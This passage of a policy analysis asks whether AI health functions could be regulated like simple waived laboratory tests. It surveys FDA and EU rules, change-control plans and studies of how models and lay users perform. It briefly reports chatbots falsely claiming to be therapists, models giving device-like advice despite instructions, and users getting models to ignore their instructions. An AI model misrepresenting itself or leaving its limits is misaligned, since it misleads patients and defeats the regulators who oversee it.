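| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

FDA used a similar matrix in its 2019 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* gives FDA's examples. Mild to moderate seasonal allergies are non-serious. A condition is serious if an accurate diagnosis is vital to avoid, for example, an unnecessary biopsy. It is critical if an accurate diagnosis is needed to prevent death or long-term disability. FDA also considered whether the software was meant for clinicians or patients.

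The retinal device falls in category III if its result counts as a diagnosis of a serious condition, or category II if it counts as sorting patients for referral. The chatbot could fall almost anywhere, because someone with hay fever and someone having a stroke may both use it, and the same software could be in category II for one and IV for the other. An authority would presumably have to go by the worst case. But a developer could move the worst case from IV down to II by stating that its chatbot only informs people and does not diagnose, even though users might still follow its advice exactly.

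CLIA's seven criteria leave out harm, partly because CDC could not find a valid way to estimate it. The matrix sorts by harm but avoids the estimate by using broad categories. The column stands in for the chance that someone acts on the result, and the row for the damage if they do. This is crude, but probably better than leaving harm out.

However, the matrix doesn't account for how often the software is wrong, so an excellent device and a terrible one that do the same job fall into the same category. Under this approach, a finger-prick HIV test would rank near the top because a missed infection is so serious, and it might never have been used outside the laboratory. CLIA allowed that use because untrained people almost never get the test wrong.

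The two methods measure different things, so an authority could use both. It could decide how many errors to accept based on the harm they would cause, then test whether ordinary users stay within that limit. For example, it might tolerate one serious injury per 100,000 uses.

highest acceptable error rate = tolerable rate of injury ÷ chance that an error causes injury

If half of all errors would cause serious injury, the function may be wrong no more than once in 50,000 uses. If only one error in 1,000 would cause one, it may be wrong up to once in 100 uses. FDA already does something like this for waivers, where it expects trained and untrained operators to agree more closely on tests whose errors are more dangerous. The difficulty CDC described applies here too, since someone has to estimate the chance that an error causes injury. An authority could at least publish its estimate and revise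 it as evidence came in.

Current proposals for clinical AI tend to sort functions by harm alone, which leaves little room for a waiver. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers systems that use a language model to grade text, often text written by another model, and sorts them into three tiers of clinical risk. The lowest tier covers uses with no direct effect on patients, such as summarising research. From the middle tier upwards, a person has to verify the output before any clinical use, even for a routine job such as extracting a list of medicines from a patient's record. An institution can move up to riskier uses by meeting the requirements at each level. CLIA, by contrast, grants the waiver based on the product, so a site that has never run a test before can start the day its certificate arrives.

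### The 2026 request for information

On 16 July 2026, CMS and CDC asked the public how they should update the CLIA regulations, which date from 1992. Their request for information does not change any rules. *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, summarizes the questions. The agencies asked how laboratories use algorithms after a test has run, particularly software that helps interpret genetic tests and tissue slides. They also asked how laboratories verify that this software works, along with the computers and monitors that display the images, and whether the regulations should address automation, cloud computing and AI in high complexity tests.

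CMS guidance has generally treated "data-only facilities" as outside CLIA. These facilities handle no specimens but analyse genetic data or images, or calculate a patient's risk. CLIA covers the examination of materials "derived from the human body", and an advisory workgroup argued in CDC's *CLIA Regulations Assessment Workgroup Report* that images and data are derived from those materials too. On that reading, a company that only runs software on a laboratory's images might need a CLIA certificate.

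None of the questions that Epstein Becker Green lists is about waived tests or the criteria for a waiver. The closest is about calibration. Many small analysers are calibrated at the factory and users can't adjust them, yet the rules still require regular calibration checks. Waived sites only have to follow the manufacturer's instructions, so this requirement mostly affects simple devices in the moderate category. In 1995, the same complaint led HHS to propose a category with lighter requirements for accurate, easy tests.

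Discoveries in Health Policy's *Tying Together* (2026), a blog post on the summer's policy changes, describes two CMS payment proposals of 2 and 14 July. In the first, CMS took the view that software analysis of digitised pathology slides is not a clinical laboratory service, and in both it proposed to take a group of these tests off the laboratory fee schedule. ADLM objected that separating the algorithm from the laboratory work behind it, without comparable quality rules, could lead to care based on unreliable information. ADLM argued that if CMS wants places without CLIA certificates to do these analyses, it should first specify how it will regulate them.

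The College of American Pathologists (CAP) takes the opposite view to CMS. According to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), CAP holds that clinical AI is among the laboratory director's responsibilities under CLIA, and it has revised the checklist its inspectors use to cover digital algorithms and AI. In its comments on the request, summarised in CAP's *CLIA's future is on the table* (2026), CAP said that AI can assist a pathologist but cannot make a diagnosis or take responsibility for a patient's care. It also told the agencies that laboratories can't validate a system properly if its maker withholds essential information as proprietary. It asked them to keep the rules neutral between technologies and not to expand CLIA.

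CAP wants AI that interprets laboratory results to fall under the full laboratory rules, with a pathologist in charge, while CMS's payment proposals would put at least some of it outside CLIA. Software outside CLIA needs no certificate, so it would face fewer CLIA duties than a pregnancy test in a pharmacy. A waived category for AI would fall between these two positions, with a registered site, a defined use and binding instructions. The agencies did not ask about such a category, and CAP's published recommendations do not propose one, since CAP holds that no laboratory test deserves a waiver.

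Comments closed on 14 September. Epstein Becker Green thinks formal proposals on particular topics are possible, if not likely, within one to three years. Congress might act first. Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Dunn, the Enhancing CLIA Act, that would bring patients' digital laboratory data and software run elsewhere into CLIA's scope and require a similar request for information at least every five years. The advisory committee that questioned the seven criteria in 1992 can't examine any AI version of them, because HHS dissolved it in 2025.

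## Whether an AI function can be named and fixed as a test is

A waived test has one stated use and comes with its chemistry built in. The waiver doesn't cover a modified test, so the authority knows what it has waived and can expect clinics to be using the same test years later.

The argument for sorting AI functions as laboratory tests are sorted assumes that an authority can name a function and set its limits, and that the function people use stays the same as the one the authority approved. An AI product built to do one job can meet both conditions. General chatbots, which many people consult about their health, do not.

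### Intended use

The closest thing in US device law to a test's stated use is "intended use", the purpose for which a company offers a product. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), AI is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. FDA doesn't usually regulate AI for administrative work such as scheduling or billing. The same technology can be a device or not, depending on its intended use. In its guidance on decision support, FDA (2026) gives the example of software that analyses images of the retina to control entry to a building, which is not a device, whereas software that analyses the same images for signs of eye disease is.

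A company can't always avoid regulation through careful wording. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that a product's claims or functions can bring it under FDA oversight if they suggest clinical decision-making, even when the product seems low-risk.

The intended use of an FDA-cleared device can be as specific as a test's package insert. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the insulin app UpDoc is a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes, and people with type 1 should not use it. A clinician sets the treatment plan, the patient reports blood sugar readings, and the software tells the patient how much insulin to take under that plan. An authority could name and limit this function about as well as it can a laboratory test.

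However, intended use mainly restricts the company that sells the device. A doctor may generally use a cleared device for another purpose (off-label use), and FDA doesn't regulate that decision. CLIA restricts the user, because a waived site that departs from the instructions loses the benefit of the waiver. An AI waiver would need a similar rule, or clinics could lawfully use a waived function in ways nobody had tested.

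### Which decision support is a device

The 21st Century Cures Act took some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps people make decisions about patients, out of the legal definition of a device. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
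3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

FDA published its interpretation of these criteria in 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics thought the agency had added conditions not in the statute. FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January.

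The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. FDA still holds that such software fails the third criterion, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Covington notes that FDA did not define the phrase. FDA also now considers urgency only under the fourth criterion, because a professional who must act at once has no time to review the software's reasons.

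The examples below come from FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) and from a town hall that FDA held in March.

| What the software does | FDA's position | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lists suitable cholesterol drugs for a doctor to consider | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis | It offers options drawn from the patient's record |
| Recommends one antibiotic to a doctor, where only one is appropriate | FDA does not enforce the device rules | It gives a single answer, but a doctor can check it |
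| Does the same, but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Device | It interprets a signal |
| Predicts a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device | The doctor has too little time to review the basis |
| Drafts a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | FDA does not enforce the device rules | The radiologist has already read the image |
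| Does the same, but also reads the image | Device | It analyses a medical image |
| Calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient | Device | The user is a patient, and the decision is urgent |

FDA can evidently define software functions in fine detail, which supports the first premise. Adding one input or shortening the time frame is enough to change how a function is classified. FDA treats a single laboratory blood sugar result as medical information but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern.

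But FDA leaves this decision support software outside the device rules because an expert will check it, while a test gets a waiver because it doesn't need an expert. Software that advises patients on treatment doesn't meet the third criterion, so an authority looking for AI functions that ordinary people could use alone would find most of them among the products that FDA regulates as devices.

Language models make the fourth criterion harder to apply. At the town hall, FDA's Aneesh Deoras said that software using a large language model may qualify if it gives the professional enough information to review the recommendation independently. But a model can write a clear justification for almost any recommendation, and the justification may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. FDA also acknowledges automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

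### Where general chatbots fall

Software that recommends treatment to patients is a device, yet MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside FDA's authority. The reason is intended use, since a company that offers a general assistant for writing, coding and answering questions hasn't offered it for diagnosis, even if many people use it that way. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told an FDA advisory committee that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health.

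The boundary has become less clear as companies add health features. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, McCarty (2026) thought that professional use of it could bring the company under FDA's authority. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

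A company that states a narrow medical purpose has to satisfy FDA, while a company whose product will discuss any symptom may not have to, provided it claims no medical purpose. Under CLIA, by contrast, a test that nobody has categorised counts as high complexity. An authority that copied CLIA would treat an AI system with no defined function as needing expert supervision. That would be hard to enforce against a chatbot that people use at home, but it could apply to clinics and pharmacies.

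### Whether FDA has authorised a generative device

In September 2026, HHS spokesperson Grace Davis Jamison told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but no generative ones, meaning devices that produce new content such as text or images.

UpDoc's clearance seems to contradict this. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that on 25 June UpDoc announced clearance for what it called the first medical software using patient-facing large language models. The two statements may be compatible, because a 2024 FDA document defined a generative device as one in which generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality". In UpDoc, conventional software calculates the insulin dose. If a language model only collects the patient's readings, FDA may not regard it as integral.

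The public documents don't settle the question. FDA's summary mentions voice and text conversations but no language model. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, could not tell in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) whether the company's announcement referred to the clearance of December 2025 or to a later one. News reports in 2024 had described the company as using several models, including GPT-4. The clearance specifies which patients UpDoc is for, but not which model it uses to converse with them.

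Other products come close to the line:

- FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray software in September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). It uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, but its job is to find and mark suspected abnormalities, not to write a report.
- Harrison.ai has software that drafts radiology reports. The company announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that FDA had given it a status that speeds up review, which is not permission to sell.
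- An FDA pilot called TEMPO lets some companies collect data from real use without authorisation before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice.

FDA is still deciding how to judge such products. On 18 August 2026 it issued a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it described as neither guidance nor a change of policy. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA left open which generative functions are devices.

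*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a "competency-based" assessment that FDA is considering for generative devices, because their possible inputs and outputs may be too many to test. The assessment is modelled on the way doctors qualify, with a set of benchmark tests similar to examinations, followed by checks in clinical conditions and regular re-evaluation. An authority can waive a test strip after testing the few things that can go wrong with it. If FDA has to examine an AI system the way new doctors are examined, the system probably isn't a function in the sense that a waiver requires.

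### The EU's exemption for narrow tasks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already contains a rule that works somewhat like a waiver. The Act imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because an annex to the Act lists their use. These uses include selecting job applicants, marking exams, deciding who gets public benefits and prioritising emergency patients.

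Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a document.
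- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing the person's judgement.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

The company that provides the system decides whether it qualifies. The company must write down its reasoning before release and show the document to national authorities if they ask. It must also register itself and the system in an EU database. Under the 2024 text, the entry includes the system's intended purpose, the condition the company relies on and a short summary of its reasons. If an authority concludes that the system is high-risk, it can order the company to comply and can fine a company that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

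Systems that profile people can never use the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, behaviour or performance at work. A listed system that ranked emergency patients by how sick they seemed would therefore almost certainly remain high-risk, however narrow its task.

Most medical AI can't use the exemption either, because it is high-risk under a different rule. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act automatically treats AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess them before sale, which covers devices in the EU's classes IIa, IIb and III. The paper's case study is software that sorts prostate scans. When the software rules out significant cancer with enough confidence, its result becomes the final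 diagnosis, and a radiologist reads the other scans. The software does one well-defined job, but it can't be exempt under Article 6(3).

| | CLIA waiver | Article 6(3) exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | FDA, or automatically for home tests | The company, though an authority can overrule it |
| Standard | Simple, with an insignificant risk of a wrong result | No significant risk of harm, and a minor role in the decision |
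| Evidence before release | Often studies of misuse and of untrained operators | The company's written assessment |
| What goes on record | Each site that runs waived tests | The company and the system |

Providers have not needed the exemption so far, because the duties it lifts don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

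The obvious objection is that companies judge their own products, and the history of waivers suggests that this matters. FDA rejected about half of the waiver applications it decided between 2008 and 2012. If makers had been able to waive their own tests, the rejected tests would presumably have reached untrained users too. Some may have been good tests with poor studies, but nobody could have identified which ones.

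Defenders of the exemption can reply that an exempt system does less than a waived test. A person still makes the decision after the software has sorted the documents, whereas a clinic may act directly on the result of a waived test. This defence is fair, but it limits the comparison, because Article 6(3) exempts systems for playing a minor part in decisions rather than for giving people answers safely. A task that sounds narrow and procedural can also decide an outcome. If software sorts applications into complete and incomplete and nobody reads the incomplete ones, it has in effect rejected those applicants. It should then fail the requirement not to influence the outcome, though an authority would have to look at how the office works to find out.

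### Planned changes

Laboratory law treats any modified test as high complexity. An AI developer can't follow such a simple rule, because it may need to fix faults and add features often. The developer can also update the software at every clinic overnight, without anyone there doing anything.

FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker gets approval for future changes in advance. Covington notes that FDA accepted the first plans as early as 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them. A plan works as follows:

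1. The maker lists the specific changes it expects to make.
2. It sets out how it will test each one, what results count as a pass, and how it will tell users.
3. It assesses the risks of the changes, separately and together.
4. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it agrees, the plan becomes part of the clearance.
5. When the maker makes a listed change, it runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without asking FDA again.
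6. If the new version fails, the maker can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan goes through the ordinary rules, and FDA told UpDoc in its clearance letter that a major change of intended use needs a new submission.

UpDoc's plan shows what FDA will accept. FDA refers to six kinds of change in its summary but lists five.

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Default values and definitions | The target range for fasting blood sugar, or the maximum insulin dose a clinician can set |
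| Insulin products | Adding a newly approved insulin |
| Dosing features | Adjusting a dose for the carbohydrates in a meal |
| Screens and languages | Adding Spanish or Mandarin |
| Ways of entering data | Importing readings from Apple HealthKit |

Every change must pass all of the automated tests. The dosing calculation must always give the same dose for the same readings under the same plan. Readings that the app imports must match typed ones exactly, with no errors in converting units. Some countries measure blood sugar in millimoles per litre and others in milligrams per decilitre. A normal reading of 6 millimoles per litre is about 108 milligrams per decilitre, so if the app took the 6 for milligrams, it would treat a healthy reading as a life-threatening emergency.

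The plan's requirements are strict for arithmetic but seem looser for conversation. FDA classes a new language as a change to the user interface, but if a language model interprets what patients say, its performance in Mandarin needs testing as much as a new formula does. The plan doesn't list replacing the model, so the maker would have to decide under the ordinary rules whether that needed a new submission. The dosing features are also hard to reconcile with the requirement not to alter core clinical decisions, since they add a new way to calculate a dose.

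An AI waiver could combine the two approaches. A function would keep its waiver through changes the authority had approved in advance. After any other change, it would return to expert supervision until the maker had tested it again. Laboratory law mostly addresses changes by the user, so the authority would also need a way to learn of changes by the maker. A plan relies on the maker to run the tests and report the results honestly, which LeadCare's maker did not do.

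### Changes nobody planned

Many device makers will build on models that belong to other companies, which can update or withdraw them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarizes the discussion paper, in which FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. FDA also suggests letting model developers send it confidential files about their models, and device makers could cite those files. Because submitting them would be voluntary, FDA might still know little about the model inside a device.

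Makers can avoid part of the problem by freezing the model. As of November 2024, FDA had not approved any device that keeps learning while in use, according to the Norwegian Directorate of Health. The EU's position is less settled, and Shojaei and colleagues found that guidance on modifying AI systems was limited.

Even a frozen model can get worse, because its results depend on things outside the software. Suppose a retinal-screening device finds 90 of every 100 patients with eye disease. The clinic then buys a camera that takes darker photographs, and the device finds only 75 with the same software. A test strip is better protected because its maker seals most of the process inside it. The maker of a retinal device could get some of the same protection by naming the approved cameras in its instructions and making the software reject photographs from any other.

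A change in the patients being tested can also make results less reliable. The table assumes that a clinic screens 1,000 people with a device that finds 90% of those with the disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it.

| | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients correctly referred | 180 | 45 |
| Patients referred needlessly | 80 | 95 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 69% | 32% |
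| Patients missed | 20 | 5 |

The device performs equally well in both columns, but if the clinic starts screening younger and healthier people, most of its referrals become false alarms. Laboratory tests have this problem too. With AI, the 90% figures may also fall when the patients or equipment differ from those in the developer's data.

In September 2025, FDA asked for comments on how to measure AI devices in real use and what should trigger a reassessment, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports. Lenz notes that the quality rules for devices require new verification after a design change, so a model that drifts without a design change may not trigger it. In the discussion paper, FDA raises the possibility of repeating the original benchmark tests at intervals. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in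 return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to make that trade in practice. The trade would suit waived functions poorly, because their users are the least equipped to do the monitoring.

### Keeping a general model to one job

A skeptic might object that AI functions can't be fixed because a general model never has only one. The model inside a prescription-renewal service may also be able to discuss cancer, write a legal letter or suggest a dose, even if its maker didn't intend it to, while a urine pregnancy strip has no such extra abilities.

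The reply is that an authority would approve the product, not the model. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that FDA would evaluate the final device users see, not the foundation model alone. How well a product confines its model depends on where the maker puts the limit.

The weakest method is to tell the model what not to do. Gary Weissman and two colleagues tested it in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025). They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 FDA's criteria for decision support that is not a device, then presented clinical scenarios. Both models stayed within the criteria on preventive care. In emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and about half of Llama-3's amounted to advice that only a regulated device may give. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but an authority would need to test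 each one, and a user can always try to get a model to ignore its instructions. Agnew told FDA's advisers that some consumer chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, which shows how loose the limits can be in ordinary use.

A stronger method is to restrict the product's output. DeepHealth's software marks suspected abnormalities on a chest X-ray, so a user can't ask it about a rash. UpDoc combines a free conversation with a fixed calculation. Whatever the patient says, a formula calculates the dose within limits the clinician has set.

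According to Innolitics, the weak point in such a design is whether the model passes the right facts to the formula. If a patient says that her blood sugar was "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the formula may correctly calculate a higher dose from the wrong number. The app could reduce this risk by showing her the number and asking her to confirm it. FDA's summary of UpDoc describes usability studies in which patients and clinicians performed all the critical tasks safely, but no clinical studies. Little public evidence exists yet on how well these designs perform after release.

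AI agents, which plan a series of steps and use other software, make this kind of limit harder to build. FDA acknowledges in the discussion paper that agents may need extra oversight, but it proposes no separate rules for them. In practice, an agent is limited by the tools it can use. One that can only read a medication list and send a renewal request is still close to a single function. If it can also search the internet, write to the patient's record and contact the pharmacy, its maker can no longer list everything it might do.

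Laboratory testing doesn't always stay within its limits either. Inspectors found that 5% of the waived sites they visited were running tests that were not waived. Those sites had to choose to go beyond their certification, whereas a patient can take a loosely confined AI system outside its approved use just by asking another question. An authority could address this by applying FDA's preference for lock-outs over warnings to AI. It would give a maker credit for limits that the software enforces whatever the model produces, but not for instructions that the model is supposed to follow.

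## Whether simple tasks are safe ones for AI

Simple laboratory tests go wrong less often because the operator has fewer chances to make a mistake. An AI system also replaces the user's own judgement about the answer, so a person can use it exactly as its maker intended and still get a wrong answer.

The case for sorting AI functions in the same way assumes that functions rated simple before release will produce few errors when unskilled people use them. If AI reliably succeeded at whatever people find easy, the authority could ask people to rate the tasks and waive those rated easy.

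### Human difficulty and model errors

The best-known test of that idea is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). It tested 32 language models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, which were released between 2020 and 2023 and are now old. The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble words, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions, and rearrange information, for example by putting a patient's medicines in alphabetical order. The researchers asked each question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers.

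They also asked people, mostly without special expertise, how hard such questions were. For most kinds of task, they then found a measurable feature that matched people's expectations, such as the number of letters in an anagram, and converted it to a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35.

The models did better on the questions that people expected to be easier, so those expectations were a useful rough guide. But no model family was free of errors on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model got even 60% right at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

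The later models were also less likely to decline to answer. Models trained on human feedback gave plausible wrong answers where early models had produced text that didn't answer the question, so they had lost what a laboratory would call a fail-safe.

In a second study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right. They accepted wrong answers too often almost everywhere, including on easy questions. They did well enough only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams can be hard to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution by comparing the letters. How easily a user can check an answer may therefore matter more than how easily they could have produced it.

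### Whether newer models still fail unevenly

Zhou and colleagues left out models that use other software or work through a problem step by step, as today's leading models do, and warned that these might behave differently. The newer models make far fewer mistakes on easy questions but still make some.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 current models 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote the questions in groups of four that pose the same task with different details. They then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a group four times.

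| Model | Right on a single attempt | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

On average, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only some of the time. A maker can find the consistent failures by testing, but the occasional ones are harder to catch, because a model may answer a question correctly during testing and get it wrong the next day.

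Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these scores don't show how often models fail on easy tasks. They are more useful for comparing kinds of task. Across 19 kinds, models tended to do better on those that people found harder, with a correlation of −0.64 (−1 would be a complete reversal). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among those where models were least accurate. The selection method may have exaggerated the reversal, since people are also likely to fail a logic question that is hard enough for a model to get wrong.

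About three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes of perception, such as miscounting or misjudging a position. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports an even wider gap on 85 visual puzzles, with three people averaging 96.1% and the best model, GPT-5.5, solving 10.6%. Stronger models have come out since, but the pattern should worry anyone who plans to waive a function because it only involves looking at a picture.

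In studies that did not select questions for defeating models, questions that were harder for people also tended to be harder for models, but only weakly. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, the correlation between difficulty for students and for models was about 0.32 in one examination and 0.33 in the other, over more than 3,200 questions each, so difficulty for students accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in difficulty for models. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that every human judgement had got wrong.

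Making a task easier can even make a model worse at it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested models on well-known puzzles with the difficulty removed, as if the farmer in the river-crossing puzzle had a boat big enough for everything. Models that could solve the originals tended to fail the trivial versions, partly because they had memorised the originals. Kelly and colleagues still saw this error in 8% of wrong answers in 2026. A medical equivalent would be a patient whose complaint sounds like a common cold except for one important detail.

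The authority couldn't get a better rating by asking the model how difficult a task is. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems without solving them. The models could identify the very hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest were barely related to their success in solving them.

### Lay people with a chatbot

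The closest AI equivalent of a waiver study with untrained operators is a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024 and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the reader had the symptoms. The conditions ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain.

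Participants chose the level of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led to that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a website they trusted, such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

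| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | At most about 48% | No significant difference from people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which is where the figure of 48% comes from. The chatbot users did worse than the control group on that question and no better on the other.

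Much of the loss happened during the conversation. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the chats, depending on the model, compared with about 95% when the model read the whole scenario. Many users then left the right condition out of their final answer.

Transcripts help to explain both losses. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users kept fewer, and 38.7% of those were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the good suggestions. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

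Typing a message to a chatbot and reading the reply is simple, yet the person's part accounted for most of the failures to name a condition. Taking a history requires skill, because the doctor has to decide what to ask and notice what the patient has left out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the history were enough for the doctor to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66. With a chatbot, the patient has to do much of the history-taking without training. A scorecard that counts only the steps of operating the system would leave out this work.

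An authority that approved a chatbot based on how the model performed without users would have seen it name a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Two substitutes for real users would also have misled the authority. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 examination questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% where users succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than real people did. Approving a chatbot on such evidence would be like waiving a laboratory test after only trained staff had tried it.

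An important difference between the trial and a waiver study is that the trial's participants read about symptoms they didn't have. A real patient knows more than a written scenario contains and cares more about the answer, but may also be frightened or in pain. It is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse.

### Replies to the trial

The trial used models from 2024, and current ones know more medicine and ask better questions. Bean and colleagues acknowledged that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. The models' knowledge was not what had held users back in naming conditions, so someone would have to repeat the trial to find out whether newer models help them more.

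Knowledge may still limit the models in choosing the level of care, where they were right only 56.3% of the time on their own. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports tests in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's 2026 health service, sent more than half of true emergencies for evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of to an emergency department. In borderline cases, the advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, if a relative or friend in the scenario played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes how much such tests reveal about the models, because the test format affects the score. If so, an authority has another reason to test the product in the form people will use.

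A stronger reply concerns the interface. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom assistant built on one of Google's models. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. A fixed list of questions that medical students learn worked about as well as letting the model choose its own.

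Interviewing addresses the first of the two losses in Bean's trial, in which the model doesn't get the information it needs. In the second, participants often had the right condition on the screen and didn't choose it. The interviewing study did not address this loss, because it scored the software's list of up to five diagnoses, not what users concluded or did.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that quality depends on the product as well as the model. The researchers gave 802 American adults either an assistant designed to prepare them for a medical appointment or a plain chatbot on the same underlying model. Users and clinicians both rated the assistant higher, and the clinicians did not know which system they were judging. Their ratings were not significantly correlated, so users' satisfaction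 couldn't substitute for a clinician's judgement of quality.

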